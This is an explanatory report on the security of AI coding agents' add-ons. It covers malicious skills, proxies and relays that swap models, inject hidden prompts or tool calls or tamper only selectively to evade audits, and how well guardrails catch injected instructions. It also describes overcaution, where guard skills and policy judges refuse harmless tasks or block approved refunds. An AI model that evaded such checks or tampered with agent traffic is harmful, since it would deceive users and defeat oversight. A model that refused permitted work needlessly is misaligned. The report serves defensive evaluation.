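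The 5.4% figure is uncertain. The reviewers read in full 140 of the skills rated benign and found no threats, which suggests that the scanner misses few. But they haven't finished checking the flagged skills, so nobody knows how many are false alarms. The sample left out the most popular skills, and one publisher supplied 266 of the listings. Metano Labs, which employs some of the researchers, built the scanner and has a commercial interest in it.

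Few skill authors declare what their skills can do. Only 770 of 6,061 skills with readable headers listed any tools for pre-approval. Of those, 59% left out something the skill could do, and 39% listed something it didn't need. Unnecessary entries are worse in one respect, because they remove confirmation prompts for no benefit, while omissions mislead reviewers but leave the prompts in place.

Kapner and colleagues scanned 2,660 agent setups built from such parts in public code repositories and found that 409 (15.4%) had at least one of two weaknesses. Some gave the agent blanket permission to run a broad class of commands. Others left an MCP tool package unpinned, meaning that they didn't fix its version, so the same setup might fetch different code next month. Among setups that used MCP, 24.5% had an unpinned package. Pandey and colleagues found that of 2,871 skills that relied on outside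 software, all but 41 left at least one item unpinned.

Neither weakness means that anything bad has happened. Kapner and colleagues counted lines in configuration files, and didn't test whether anyone could exploit them or whether a sandbox would limit the damage. They also had to remove 62 findings after discovering that Claude Code already blocks the dangerous uses of one permission they had counted. The checking program contained the same error as the scanner, so their agreement had been falsely reassuring.

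### Protective skills and declared permissions

An add-on can also make skills safer to use. Liu and colleagues wrote a guard skill, a set of instructions that tells the agent how to recognise risky skills. When they merely made it available, it reduced risky actions by 0.8 to 4.2 points across four models, because an agent had to suspect a problem before consulting the guard. When they loaded it in advance, the reduction was 11.0 to 21.3 points.

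The stronger protection also made agents refuse tasks needlessly. On 40 harmless skills, agents with the guard loaded in advance refused an average of 22.5% of tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 60%. The team wrote the guard from the same list of risks it used to build the test, so the guard might work less well against kinds of risk that aren't on the list.

SkillGuard, by Pan and colleagues, enforces limits with hooks instead of asking the model to be careful. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that declares what the skill needs to do, such as reading files or sending data over the web. Before each tool call, a hook works out which permission the call requires and checks it against the manifest. If the skill hasn't declared that permission, SkillGuard blocks the call or asks the user. For shell commands, a small helper agent first examines the command and any script it would run,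 so SkillGuard can catch a harmful script that the main model never read.

The team tested SkillGuard on 50 skills, each with two harmful versions, one that disguised the attack as a normal step and one that made it obvious. The table shows results without and then with SkillGuard. The last column shows the agent's success at the user's real task during the disguised attacks.

| Agent | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Real tasks completed |
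|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard stopped roughly half of the successful attacks overall. Codex had the largest proportional improvement but completed eight fewer of its 41 tasks, a large loss for a firm that relies on the agent for work. For Claude Code, one fewer attack succeeded in each column, which is too small a difference to show that SkillGuard helped. SkillGuard also increased token use by an average of 24.7%.

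These results assume accurate manifests. Two of the researchers wrote them by studying each skill before anyone had added an attack. In a marketplace, the person who writes a malicious skill could also write its manifest and declare whatever permissions the attack needs. Honest authors would cause problems too if they were as careless with manifests as they are with tool lists. An omission would make SkillGuard interrupt legitimate work, and an unnecessary permission would let an attacker do more. A firm that wants this protection should therefore write or check the manifests itself.

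Even a perfect manifest can't prevent the misuse of a permission that the skill needs. An email skill has to be able to send email, so SkillGuard couldn't distinguish a message the user wanted from one that a hidden instruction had added. It also couldn't stop a document-editing skill from making harmful changes. SkillGuard could be more effective in practice than in the test, which approved every declared permission automatically, because real users might refuse some requests. But users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that the gain would be small.

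### What marketplaces check

Many marketplaces scan skills for malicious content. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub runs its own rule-based scanner alongside scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent, while skills.sh uses three commercial services. It lists SkillsMP as having no scanner, but Pandey and colleagues cite SkillsMP documentation that describes an automatic scan at installation. Neither team tested that scan, so a firm shouldn't rely on it.

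A scanner needs to read a skill's instructions as well as its code, because ordinary software scanners look for dangerous code and could miss a harmful request written in plain English. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 84.2% of malicious behaviour is in the main instruction file. Similarly, only two of the 139 malicious skills in *OpenSkillRisk* had the evidence entirely in other files.

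Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Among the scanners that marketplaces use, the best was Cisco's skill-scanner running with the model Qwen3.6, which missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the benign ones. If 50 of every 1,000 skills in a marketplace were malicious, a scanner with those error rates would catch about 48 of them but also flag 169 harmless skills, so nearly four out of five warnings would be wrong. Scanners often raised false alarms because they flagged a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, without checking whether it was justified.

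On ClawHub, NVIDIA's scanner advises against installing 45.8% of the skills it has checked, and warnings this frequent are easy to ignore. The scanner test left out skills with a legitimate purpose but potentially harmful behaviour, because the scanners have no separate category for them. Its published error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a marketplace would screen such skills, which resemble the context-dependent skills that most agents in *OpenSkillRisk* handled worst.

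Anthropic has a stricter process for its plugin directory. It checks every new version against its rules and runs a security scan, and some findings hold a version back until a human reviewer clears it. By default, a reviewer also publishes each version that passes, though Anthropic allows automatic publishing for later versions of some plugins. If a new version fails, the directory keeps offering the old one.

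Other defaults limit the damage from a bad update. Anthropic's community marketplace ties each plugin to an exact version of its code, and Claude Code doesn't automatically update plugins from third-party marketplaces unless someone turns that on. Administrators can also restrict which marketplaces their staff may add. Anthropic still tells users it can't verify that plugins work as intended.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) warns that skills that are harmless separately can cause harm when an agent combines them. For example, one skill might gather customer records for a report, and another might post reports to a public page. A scanner that examines each skill separately would find nothing to flag. Scanning also can't detect the effect that Zhang and colleagues measured, because there was nothing wrong with the skills they used. A firm can detect that effect only by running the agent on harmful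 requests with and without the skill, using its own model and harness.

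## What changes when a proxy carries the traffic between agent and model?

A firm can read a skill before installing it, but a proxy is harder to check because the firm may see only what goes in and what comes out. How much the firm can see depends on who runs the proxy. In the example, the IT department runs it and can look at its settings and logs. Other customers use a relay, a proxy whose operator resells access to models, often at a discount. These customers usually can't see which model the operator calls or what the operator sends to it.

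### Why encryption doesn't keep a proxy out

A proxy can read the whole exchange because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which opens a second one to the model provider. Transport Layer Security, the encryption behind most web traffic, protects data only while it travels between two machines. When someone enters a proxy's address in an agent's settings, the proxy becomes the machine at the other end of the agent's connection. It decrypts each request, chooses an account with a provider and attaches that account's access key before sending the request on.

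The connections on either side of the proxy are both properly encrypted, so the customer gets no warning. Even an ordinary proxy has to read the traffic to identify the requested model and count tokens for billing. Some requests pass through several relays in a row, and then the customer can't tell from a suspicious reply which relay changed it.

### Ordinary features that can undo a safety claim

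*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists three changes that a relay may make as part of its normal service. Each can affect a developer's safety claims.

| Change | Purpose | Possible effect on a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | Lets a harness built for one provider use another | May drop a field that requests a protection or restricts tools |
| Caching | Saves money by reusing an earlier answer | Repeated requests never reach the developer's monitoring |
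| Fallback | Keeps the agent working when a model is unavailable | The developer's claims don't cover the replacement model |

Format conversion is often harmless. LiteLLM, for example, keeps a list of the experimental Claude features that each provider supports and passes on only those, which prevents errors. But the firm needs to know whether any of its protections depend on a feature that the proxy removes.

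Fallback is the most serious of the three because it changes the model itself. The agent's records may not show the switch. Claude Code puts a model name in each request, but according to Anthropic, most gateways use their own table to decide which model that name refers to.

### Many users behind one account

Developers check single requests, look for patterns across a customer's requests, and suspend customers who keep breaking the rules. A proxy can make these patterns harder to detect, because its users may all share one account.

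OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that businesses attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one end user without revealing who it is. If one user clearly breaks the rules, OpenAI can block that identifier without affecting other users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that without identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access. Anthropic also makes user IDs optional, and says they help it identify violations more precisely.

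Suppose 100 programmers at a firm share an account and each makes 100 requests. If 40 of one programmer's requests look like attempted hacking and everyone else's are innocent, suspicious requests make up 40% of that programmer's traffic but only 0.4% of the account's. A developer that looks for accounts with a high share of suspicious requests would miss this programmer. If the developer counts suspicious requests instead, occasional false alarms from 100 programmers add up, and the firm could lose its access.

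Some resellers deliberately disguise the traffic they carry. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this data collection with requests from unrelated customers to make it harder to detect. A single prompt could look innocent, and the pattern became clear only when Anthropic saw tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

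A proxy can pass user identifiers to the model's developer. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the gateway forwards an identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta if the customer supplies one, even when the request falls back to another model. The firm can check whether its own proxy does the same. But developers have to trust that these identifiers are real, because a dishonest relay could invent a new one for every request.

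Classifiers that examine one request at a time don't need the sender's identity, so they should work about as well on a shared account. But some permissions are tied to the account. OpenAI says that access to its cyber models and their behaviour both depend on the approved organisation and project, not just the model's name. Two relays could therefore call the same model and get different behaviour because their accounts have different approvals.

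### Twenty relays and two models

In October 2026 Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more.

For each model, the team chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official service. They flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official service's by a statistically significant amount, or by at least 20 percentage points with slightly weaker evidence.

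The test flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the evidence for a link does not meet the usual 5% standard. Seven of the low-price relays and one of the others failed under all four ways of scoring the answers (p = 0.02). But the team added this stricter count after the main test missed the 5% standard, and warns against treating it as stronger evidence.

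After 11 to 18 days, the team retested 19 of the relays. Six failed both times, three failed only the first time, and two failed only the second time. The table shows how far five of the relays, which the team identifies only by number, scored below the official service.

| Relay and model | Price | Gap in first round (points) | Gap in second round (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R20, Opus 5 | Low | 59.1 | 58.3 |
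| R11, Opus 5 | Low | 57.4 | 28.0 |
| R17, Astra | Low | 24.0 | 3.2 |
| R10, Opus 5 | Same as official | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| R02, Astra | Same as official | −2.4 | 24.8 |

R02 looked fine in the first round. In the second, some of its answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and a recent Super Bowl hadn't happened yet, while other answers to the same questions were correct. These mixed answers would fit a relay that sends some of its traffic to an older model. A customer who tested R02 only once, before signing up, would have missed the problem.

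The seven-in-ten figure doesn't apply to cheap relays in general, because the sample wasn't random. The team found relays through chatbots' recommendations, community lists and web searches. They left out relays that required cryptocurrency, a large deposit or enterprise registration, or that had no English interface. They also enlarged the sample after seeing early results from four low-price relays. All six low-price relays in the original sample failed in the first round, but only one of the four added later did, so a different way of choosing relays could easily have produced a different figure.

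### Why a flag doesn't prove that the relay swapped the model

A relay could fail this test even if it calls the model it advertises. Extra instructions, a lower reasoning setting, a web search or a stored answer could change the relay's accuracy. In an early pilot, Opus got 6 of 40 questions right when the team's own prompt told models to refuse explicitly if they didn't know an answer, and 20 right after the team removed that instruction. In the second round, R12 failed on Opus only because it refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official service refused one.

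Token counts suggest that some relays add instructions. For one question to Astra, the official service reported 36 input tokens and R20 reported 4,416. The difference could hold about 3,000 words of hidden text, although R20 may have reported the wrong number. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens for identical requests. The team could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that relay charged for the extra tokens.

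A customer who wants a refund needs to know whether the relay swapped the model or only added a long hidden prompt. The difference matters less for a safety claim, because either change produces a configuration that the developer didn't test.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the relay uses the right model either. The team simulated relays that secretly took some of their answers from a cheaper model. The test detected every simulated relay when Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers, but only 4% when GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, supplied a quarter of Astra's answers. These detection rates are optimistic because the team had chosen the questions using the same cheaper models.

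### Disabled tools and inserted code

A coding agent's safety depends more on its tool calls than on its general knowledge. Some of the team's requests listed a dummy tool but told the model not to use any tools. Four relays still returned a total of 30 calls to the dummy tool, all with Opus, and 24 of them came from one relay. The official services returned none, and no relay returned any in the second round.

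The team's software didn't run any of the calls, and their cause is unknown. A relay may have dropped the restriction while converting a request, or added the call itself. Either way, disabling a tool in the harness may not keep it disabled. Wu and colleagues recommend that the customer's own software check every returned call against its permissions before running it. Claude Code's deny rules already work this way, because they apply after the reply has passed through the proxy.

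The team also asked for code and setup instructions, and looked for harmful packages, commands or web addresses that a relay might have inserted. They confirmed none in 3,332 responses. If the responses were independent and the review missed nothing, the true rate of insertion would probably be below 0.09%.

This result is reassuring, but the team sent only simple requests, with no passwords to steal and no tools to run. Xie and colleagues point out that a malicious relay could limit its tampering to requests that contain a particular tool or keyword, or start only after a certain number of requests, so an auditor would see nothing wrong. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) surveyed 428 routers and found nine that inserted harmful tool calls. The two studies don't contradict each other, because if 2.1% of all relays did this, a random sample of 20 would contain none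 of them about 65% of the time.

### An earlier audit of shadow APIs

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found similar problems with older models. They studied shadow APIs, relays that sell access to models in regions where the developer doesn't offer it, without disclosing their source. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested three popular ones with eight models each.

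Researchers used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to set questions with those of known models and picks the closest match. In 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83%), the closest match wasn't the advertised model. When they tried the method on services whose real model they knew, it was right 96% of the time, so random error is unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

The 11 failures aren't equally serious. Four matched a small open model from another developer, such as Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o-mini. Three matched a different DeepSeek model from the one advertised, and in two cases a non-reasoning model seemed to have replaced a reasoning one. The other four matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, which may have been an improvement.

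Some of the matches may also be wrong. Two services that advertised GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small would probably have scored much lower.

The team also tried four jailbreaks on three of the models and had another AI model score how harmful the answers were. Harmfulness scores were sometimes higher through the shadow APIs and sometimes lower. One shadow API's score for GPT-5-mini was double the official one, but the difference, 0.04 against 0.02, is too small to mean much. The largest change was a drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which under one jailbreak scored 0.90 through Google's own service and about 0.67 through all three shadow APIs.

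The shadow APIs' lower harmfulness scores may reflect less useful answers rather than better safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the shadow APIs, and a system that answers medical questions this badly may also answer harmful requests less usefully. The fingerprint of the model behind the shadow APIs matched Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money.

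Safety researchers who test a jailbreak through a shadow API may publish the result under the name of a model that behaves quite differently when customers use it directly.

Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, so paying more might not help, though 24 combinations are too few to rule out a relationship.

### LiteLLM and the risks of an honest proxy

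The firm could avoid relays by running LiteLLM on its own servers with its own access keys. It would then control the proxy but still depend on LiteLLM's code and release process.

The two compromised LiteLLM releases that Anthropic warned its customers about appeared on 24 March 2026. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before the public Python package index quarantined them. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases. Some firms could have installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because other agent software can install LiteLLM automatically. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the whole program) were not affected, because the image fixes the version of each component.

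Attackers can also break into a genuine copy. In August, Microsoft (2026) described an intrusion that probably began with known flaws in a LiteLLM gateway exposed to the internet. The attackers looked for model providers' access keys in the running program and its database, and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. In October, Palmer (2026) reported two other flaws that could let anyone with an account on the gateway take it over. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9.

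Responding correctly to one of these problems can leave a firm exposed to another. In March LiteLLM advised customers to stay on a safe version, such as 1.82.6, or wait for a later one that it had verified. A firm that stayed on 1.82.6 would have avoided the malware but would still have had both of the October flaws. Version 1.83.0 had the same two flaws, even though LiteLLM had begun signing its Docker images with that release so that customers could confirm where they came from.

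An attacker who controls the firm's proxy has the same access as a malicious relay operator and could alter the agent's tool calls. Microsoft reported theft and mining in the LiteLLM case but did not report altered replies. A stolen key is a safety problem as well as a financial one, because the thief can misuse the model under the firm's name. Microsoft recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit, keeping the proxy's management pages off the public internet, and protecting the proxy as one of the firm's most sensitive systems.

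### Signed responses and attested hardware

Customers can test a proxy only by sampling its behaviour, which may change the next day. Researchers have proposed two kinds of stronger evidence.

One defence is for the model provider to sign each response with a secret key. The customer's software then checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the signed text. This would expose a rewritten tool call, but the proxy could still read and store everything. The signature also needs to cover the request. Otherwise, the proxy could delete "don't touch the production database" from the programmer's message, and the provider would sign a genuine answer to the altered request. Legitimate format conversion would also fail the check, because it changes the signed text.

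Attested hardware, the other option, doesn't require the provider's cooperation. Xie and colleagues built a proxy called AEGIS that handles readable text only inside an enclave, a protected part of the processor that the machine's operator can't inspect. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the program in the enclave, and the customer's software sends the request only if this fingerprint matches that of an audited version. In the team's tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack they tried and added about six milliseconds to each request.

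| Remedy | What a successful check proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signed response | The signed text came from the provider and hasn't changed since | That the request arrived unchanged, unless the signature covers it, or that nobody copied the traffic |
| Attested proxy | A particular program is handling the traffic in genuine protected hardware | That the program is harmless, or that the provider and model behave well |

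Attestation is therefore only as reliable as the audit of the program. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of AEGIS to 851 lines to make an audit practical. When they planted ten faults in the code, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Xie and colleagues also assume that the hardware is secure. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages and choose which account to use, so differences between accounts' permissions would remain.

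Signed responses need support from the provider. Wu and colleagues found that the ordinary relay services they tested offered neither remedy. AEGIS also has to pass every message on unchanged, so it can't convert formats for a harness that uses another provider's model. A firm that wanted a guardrail in its proxy would have to either put it inside the enclave, which would mean auditing a larger program, or run it on its own machines.

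## How much protection do third-party guardrails add?

The firm's security team bought a guardrail to stop harmful actions that the agent's own protections might let through, and it will probably stop some of them. In tests from 2026, some guardrails blocked nearly every attack and others made little difference. Some had no measurable effect on the agent's ordinary work, while one setup cut the number of tasks the agent completed by three quarters. The results depend largely on how the guardrail works and how well it fits the agent's job.

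### Judging text and checking actions

Many guardrails are classifiers. They read text, such as a prompt, a web page or a proposed action, and score how likely it is to be harmful. The guardrail blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. The classifier may be a small model trained for this one task, or a general model that judges the text against a written policy.

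The maker of a classifier can report its error rates on a sample of text, but can't guarantee anything about a particular action. The more closely the customer's text resembles the sample, the more informative those error rates are.

Other guardrails apply fixed rules to actions. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Before each tool call, LeanGuard looks up the relevant facts in the company's own records. It allows the call only if at least one rule permits that kind of action, the call meets every applicable requirement, no rule forbids it, and every check has the data it needs.

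Suppose a shop's agent reads a planted note that tells it to use a stranger's gift card for an exchange and claims that the customer has agreed. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The note doesn't count as confirmation because LeanGuard doesn't accept text from tool outputs as evidence.

Fixed rules can support a guarantee that no forbidden call will run. Sankar and colleagues proved that their program, LeanGuard, applies its rules correctly. In a customer service test, agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without LeanGuard and none with it. The guarantee assumes that LeanGuard receives accurate facts and that every consequential call passes through it. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes that the agent can act only through its checker. Real products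 don't always meet this condition. For example, the Codex sandbox doesn't cover tools from MCP servers.

The rules can also be wrong or incomplete. The LeanGuard team used an AI model to draft 45 rules from the written policies, then corrected them by hand. The proof would not reveal a mistake made at that stage. Rules about tool calls also can't stop harm in the agent's reply. Attacks that work through the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer service and travel sessions with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. A classifier that reads the reply is better suited to that problem.

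### Tests on prompts

Many comparisons of guardrails count their correct verdicts on a set of prompts, without running an agent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten open guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on prompts from public collections but 33.8% on 145 new ones, many of which disguised a harmful request as ordinary business or research. No model scored above 51.0% on the new prompts.

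The size of these drops is partly misleading. The public prompts included hundreds of harmless conversations, which can make a lenient guardrail look much better than it is, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful. Young's figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B appeared to fall by 26 points, but it caught only about a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in both sets.

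Newer models have done better, though on different prompts. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrail models, and one, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. The same family of guardrails can look too strict in one test and too lenient in another. Google's ShieldGemma models were much more prone to false alarms than to misses in *TRACE*, but in Young's test, two ShieldGemma models missed more than half of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only about 5% of the harmless ones.

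Independent comparisons of commercial products are harder to find. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four products in April 2026 for *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, but they work for the company that makes one of them, DKnownAI Guard. They drew 1,018 prompts from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests. Human reviewers decided that a guardrail should block 852 of the prompts and allow the other 166.

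| Product | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 96.5% | 9.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 87.2% | 10.2% |
| Azure Content Safety | 83.9% | 14.5% |

DKnownAI Guard's lead is small. It caught ten more harmful prompts than Lakera Guard and wrongly blocked one fewer harmless prompt than AWS, and chance could explain either difference. The team also chose the cut-offs, counting any Azure harm score above zero as a block but counting Lakera's detections only when they were rated high-confidence. Different cut-offs would have changed both how many harmful prompts were caught and how many harmless ones were blocked.

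The harmless prompts all came from collections of harmful ones, so most were borderline, and a firm should expect fewer false alarms on ordinary work. Because the test used prompts rather than tool calls, it provides some evidence about which products recognise a written attack, but almost none about which would stop a coding agent from deleting a database.

### Tests on the material agents read

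An agent's guardrail has to handle files, database records and confirmation messages as well as prompts. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested open guardrails on attacks planted in emails and tables. PIGuard, a small detector, caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables, and Mozilla.ai judged it effective.

Mozilla.ai also used two judge models to check whether an agent had chosen a suitable tool and supplied the right details, but neither was reliable. FlowJudge often gave different verdicts when it judged the same calls again. Its agreement between runs was about 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither judge was designed for this task, so the result mainly shows that a firm shouldn't assume a general-purpose judge can check tool calls.

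The praise for PIGuard now looks premature. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, the benchmark Mozilla.ai had used. Liu tested fifteen detectors on BIPIA and on two benchmarks that simulate working agents, AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tasks) and τ-bench (customer service).

Liu first replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attacker present, so that any alarm had to be false. Liu then added attacks and set each detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of harmless outputs. The table shows four of the detectors. The second column shows false alarms at each detector's usual threshold.

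| Detector | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 17.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

At its usual threshold, PIGuard treated the message "Password updated." as an attack. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which affected 59.8% of tasks because a task usually produces several outputs.

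The share of attacks a detector caught on one benchmark poorly predicted the share it caught on another. False alarms were more consistent, since detectors that raised many on AgentDojo tended to raise many on τ-bench too. A firm can easily measure false alarms by running a guardrail on records its agent has already handled safely. Measuring detection is harder because it requires a realistic set of attacks. Adaptive attackers, who adjust their methods to the defence they face, succeed more often than the attacks in fixed test sets.

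### Nine real alarms and 200 false ones

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause a lot of trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose the firm's agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are attacks, and the guardrail detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless calls:

- Real alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

About 4% of the 209 alarms are real, and one attack gets through. Catching that attack too would add one real alarm, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be real.

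False alarms also add up over a long task. If a guardrail has an independent 2% chance of flagging each harmless call, it would interrupt about 33% of tasks with 20 harmless calls at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

*StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 false alarms from its own guardrail. In 43.6% of them, the agent had used a sensitive tool for a legitimate purpose, and in another 25.7% it had come across something suspicious but handled it safely. Coding agents use sensitive tools constantly, so a guardrail that reacts more to the tool than to why the agent is using it will be especially disruptive for them.

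### The same agent with and without a guardrail

The most useful tests run an agent on the same tasks with and without a guardrail. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model worked as a shop's customer service agent. A simulated customer tried to talk it into breaking the shop's policy, for example by sending store credit to a new email address without approval, and changed tactics whenever the agent refused.

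The team compared two guardrails, both of which check actions that would change the shop's records. Tool-Guard applies fixed rules to the shop's data and has no access to the conversation. Policy-Guard uses a second AI model to read the policy and the conversation and decide whether the action is allowed. The table shows averages across the six models.

| Result | No guardrail | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
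|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked conversations that ended badly | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Agent took a forbidden or unauthorised action | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Agent only failed to complete the permitted action | 22.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary conversations in which the guardrail never approved a permitted action | n/a | 0.0% | 8.1% |

The first row makes the guardrails look weak because it includes conversations in which the agent resisted the attack but failed to help the customer in a permitted way, which a guardrail that only blocks actions can't fix. The second row is a fairer measure, and it shows that both guardrails cut unauthorised actions by more than half.

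Policy-Guard stopped slightly more of these actions, but it also nearly doubled the number of ordinary conversations that failed, from 91 to 174 out of 1,242. In one failed conversation, Policy-Guard blocked a refund three times, even though the shop had already approved it, because it required further proof of the review. Tool-Guard never blocked a permitted action, but it would let the agent send a password reset link to an email address on file even after the customer had said they no longer had access to that inbox.

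Guardrails helped Opus 4.8, the most resistant model, the least. Without one, it took a forbidden action in only 6.0% of attacked conversations. Its rate of bad endings fell from 28.2% to 26.7% with Tool-Guard and 25.3% with Policy-Guard, differences small enough to be due to chance. Policy-Guard still withheld approval for a permitted action in 8.2% of Opus's ordinary conversations. A firm with a strong model may therefore get much less protection from a guardrail but still face all of its drawbacks.

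The results come from only 17 kinds of attack on one simulated shop, so the average reduction in bad endings could be from about 1 to 18 points for Tool-Guard and from 3 to 18 for Policy-Guard.

Other tests also suggest the benefit depends on the model. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail on tool calls turned 30 of Claude Opus 4.5's 151 failures into successes, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. *RAIL Guard* (2026), whose authors tested their own product, found that checking only the text cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's unsafe tool calls to 2.4% but barely helped GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. A firm that changes its model should therefore retest its guardrail.

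### Which layer stops an attack?

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) recorded the traffic between agents and models to find out whether the model or the software around it had stopped each attack. In 900 runs, a hostile agent sent another agent a request that included a harmful step. Each target paired one of three agent products with one of five models from Chinese developers.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
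|---|---|
| The model refused the harmful step | 50.1% |
| The model began, then stopped by itself | 13.8% |
| The model went ahead, but the agent's software blocked it | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 27.0% |

The software seems to contribute little, but it could act only when the model had already gone along with the attack. It stopped the attack in 82 of the 325 runs where this happened, about a quarter. Han tested the agents' built-in checks, not third-party products. Han also designed the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, so the percentages don't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

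Han also found that a simple warning can make attacks much less likely to succeed. One agent labelled messages from other agents as untrusted before passing them to the model. With one model and one kind of attack, every attempt failed while the label was in place, but 12 of 20 succeeded when Han replaced it with neutral wording. An integrator can easily add a label like this.

Like the software layer in Han's study, the firm's guardrail adds protection only against attacks that everything else has missed. If the developer's filter misses 5% of attacks and the guardrail misses 20%, the two together miss 1% when their errors are independent (0.05 × 0.20) and up to 5% when their errors overlap. As in the earlier example with the 17% miss rate, the guardrail's own score isn't enough to show how much the errors overlap.

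Guardrails tend to make the same mistakes. In Young's test, 291 prompts got past at least seven of the ten models. I estimate that only about 140 would have done so if the models' errors on harmful prompts had been independent. Fixed rules are more likely to catch what a classifier misses, because a persuasive story doesn't change the facts they check, such as whose name is on a gift card.

### What blocking does to an agent's work

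Guardrails that block more attacks often block more useful work too, but the trade-off varies widely between them. *CT0* (2026) tested several guards on the same AgentDojo tasks and found that two of them reduced useful work by very different amounts. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with small models against direct prompt injection, using rules that let the agent read records but not change them.

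| Guardrail | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *CT0*, first guard model | 16 → 4 of 64 | 23 → 13 of 32 |
| *CT0*, second guard model | 16 → 2 of 64 | 23 → 22 of 32 |
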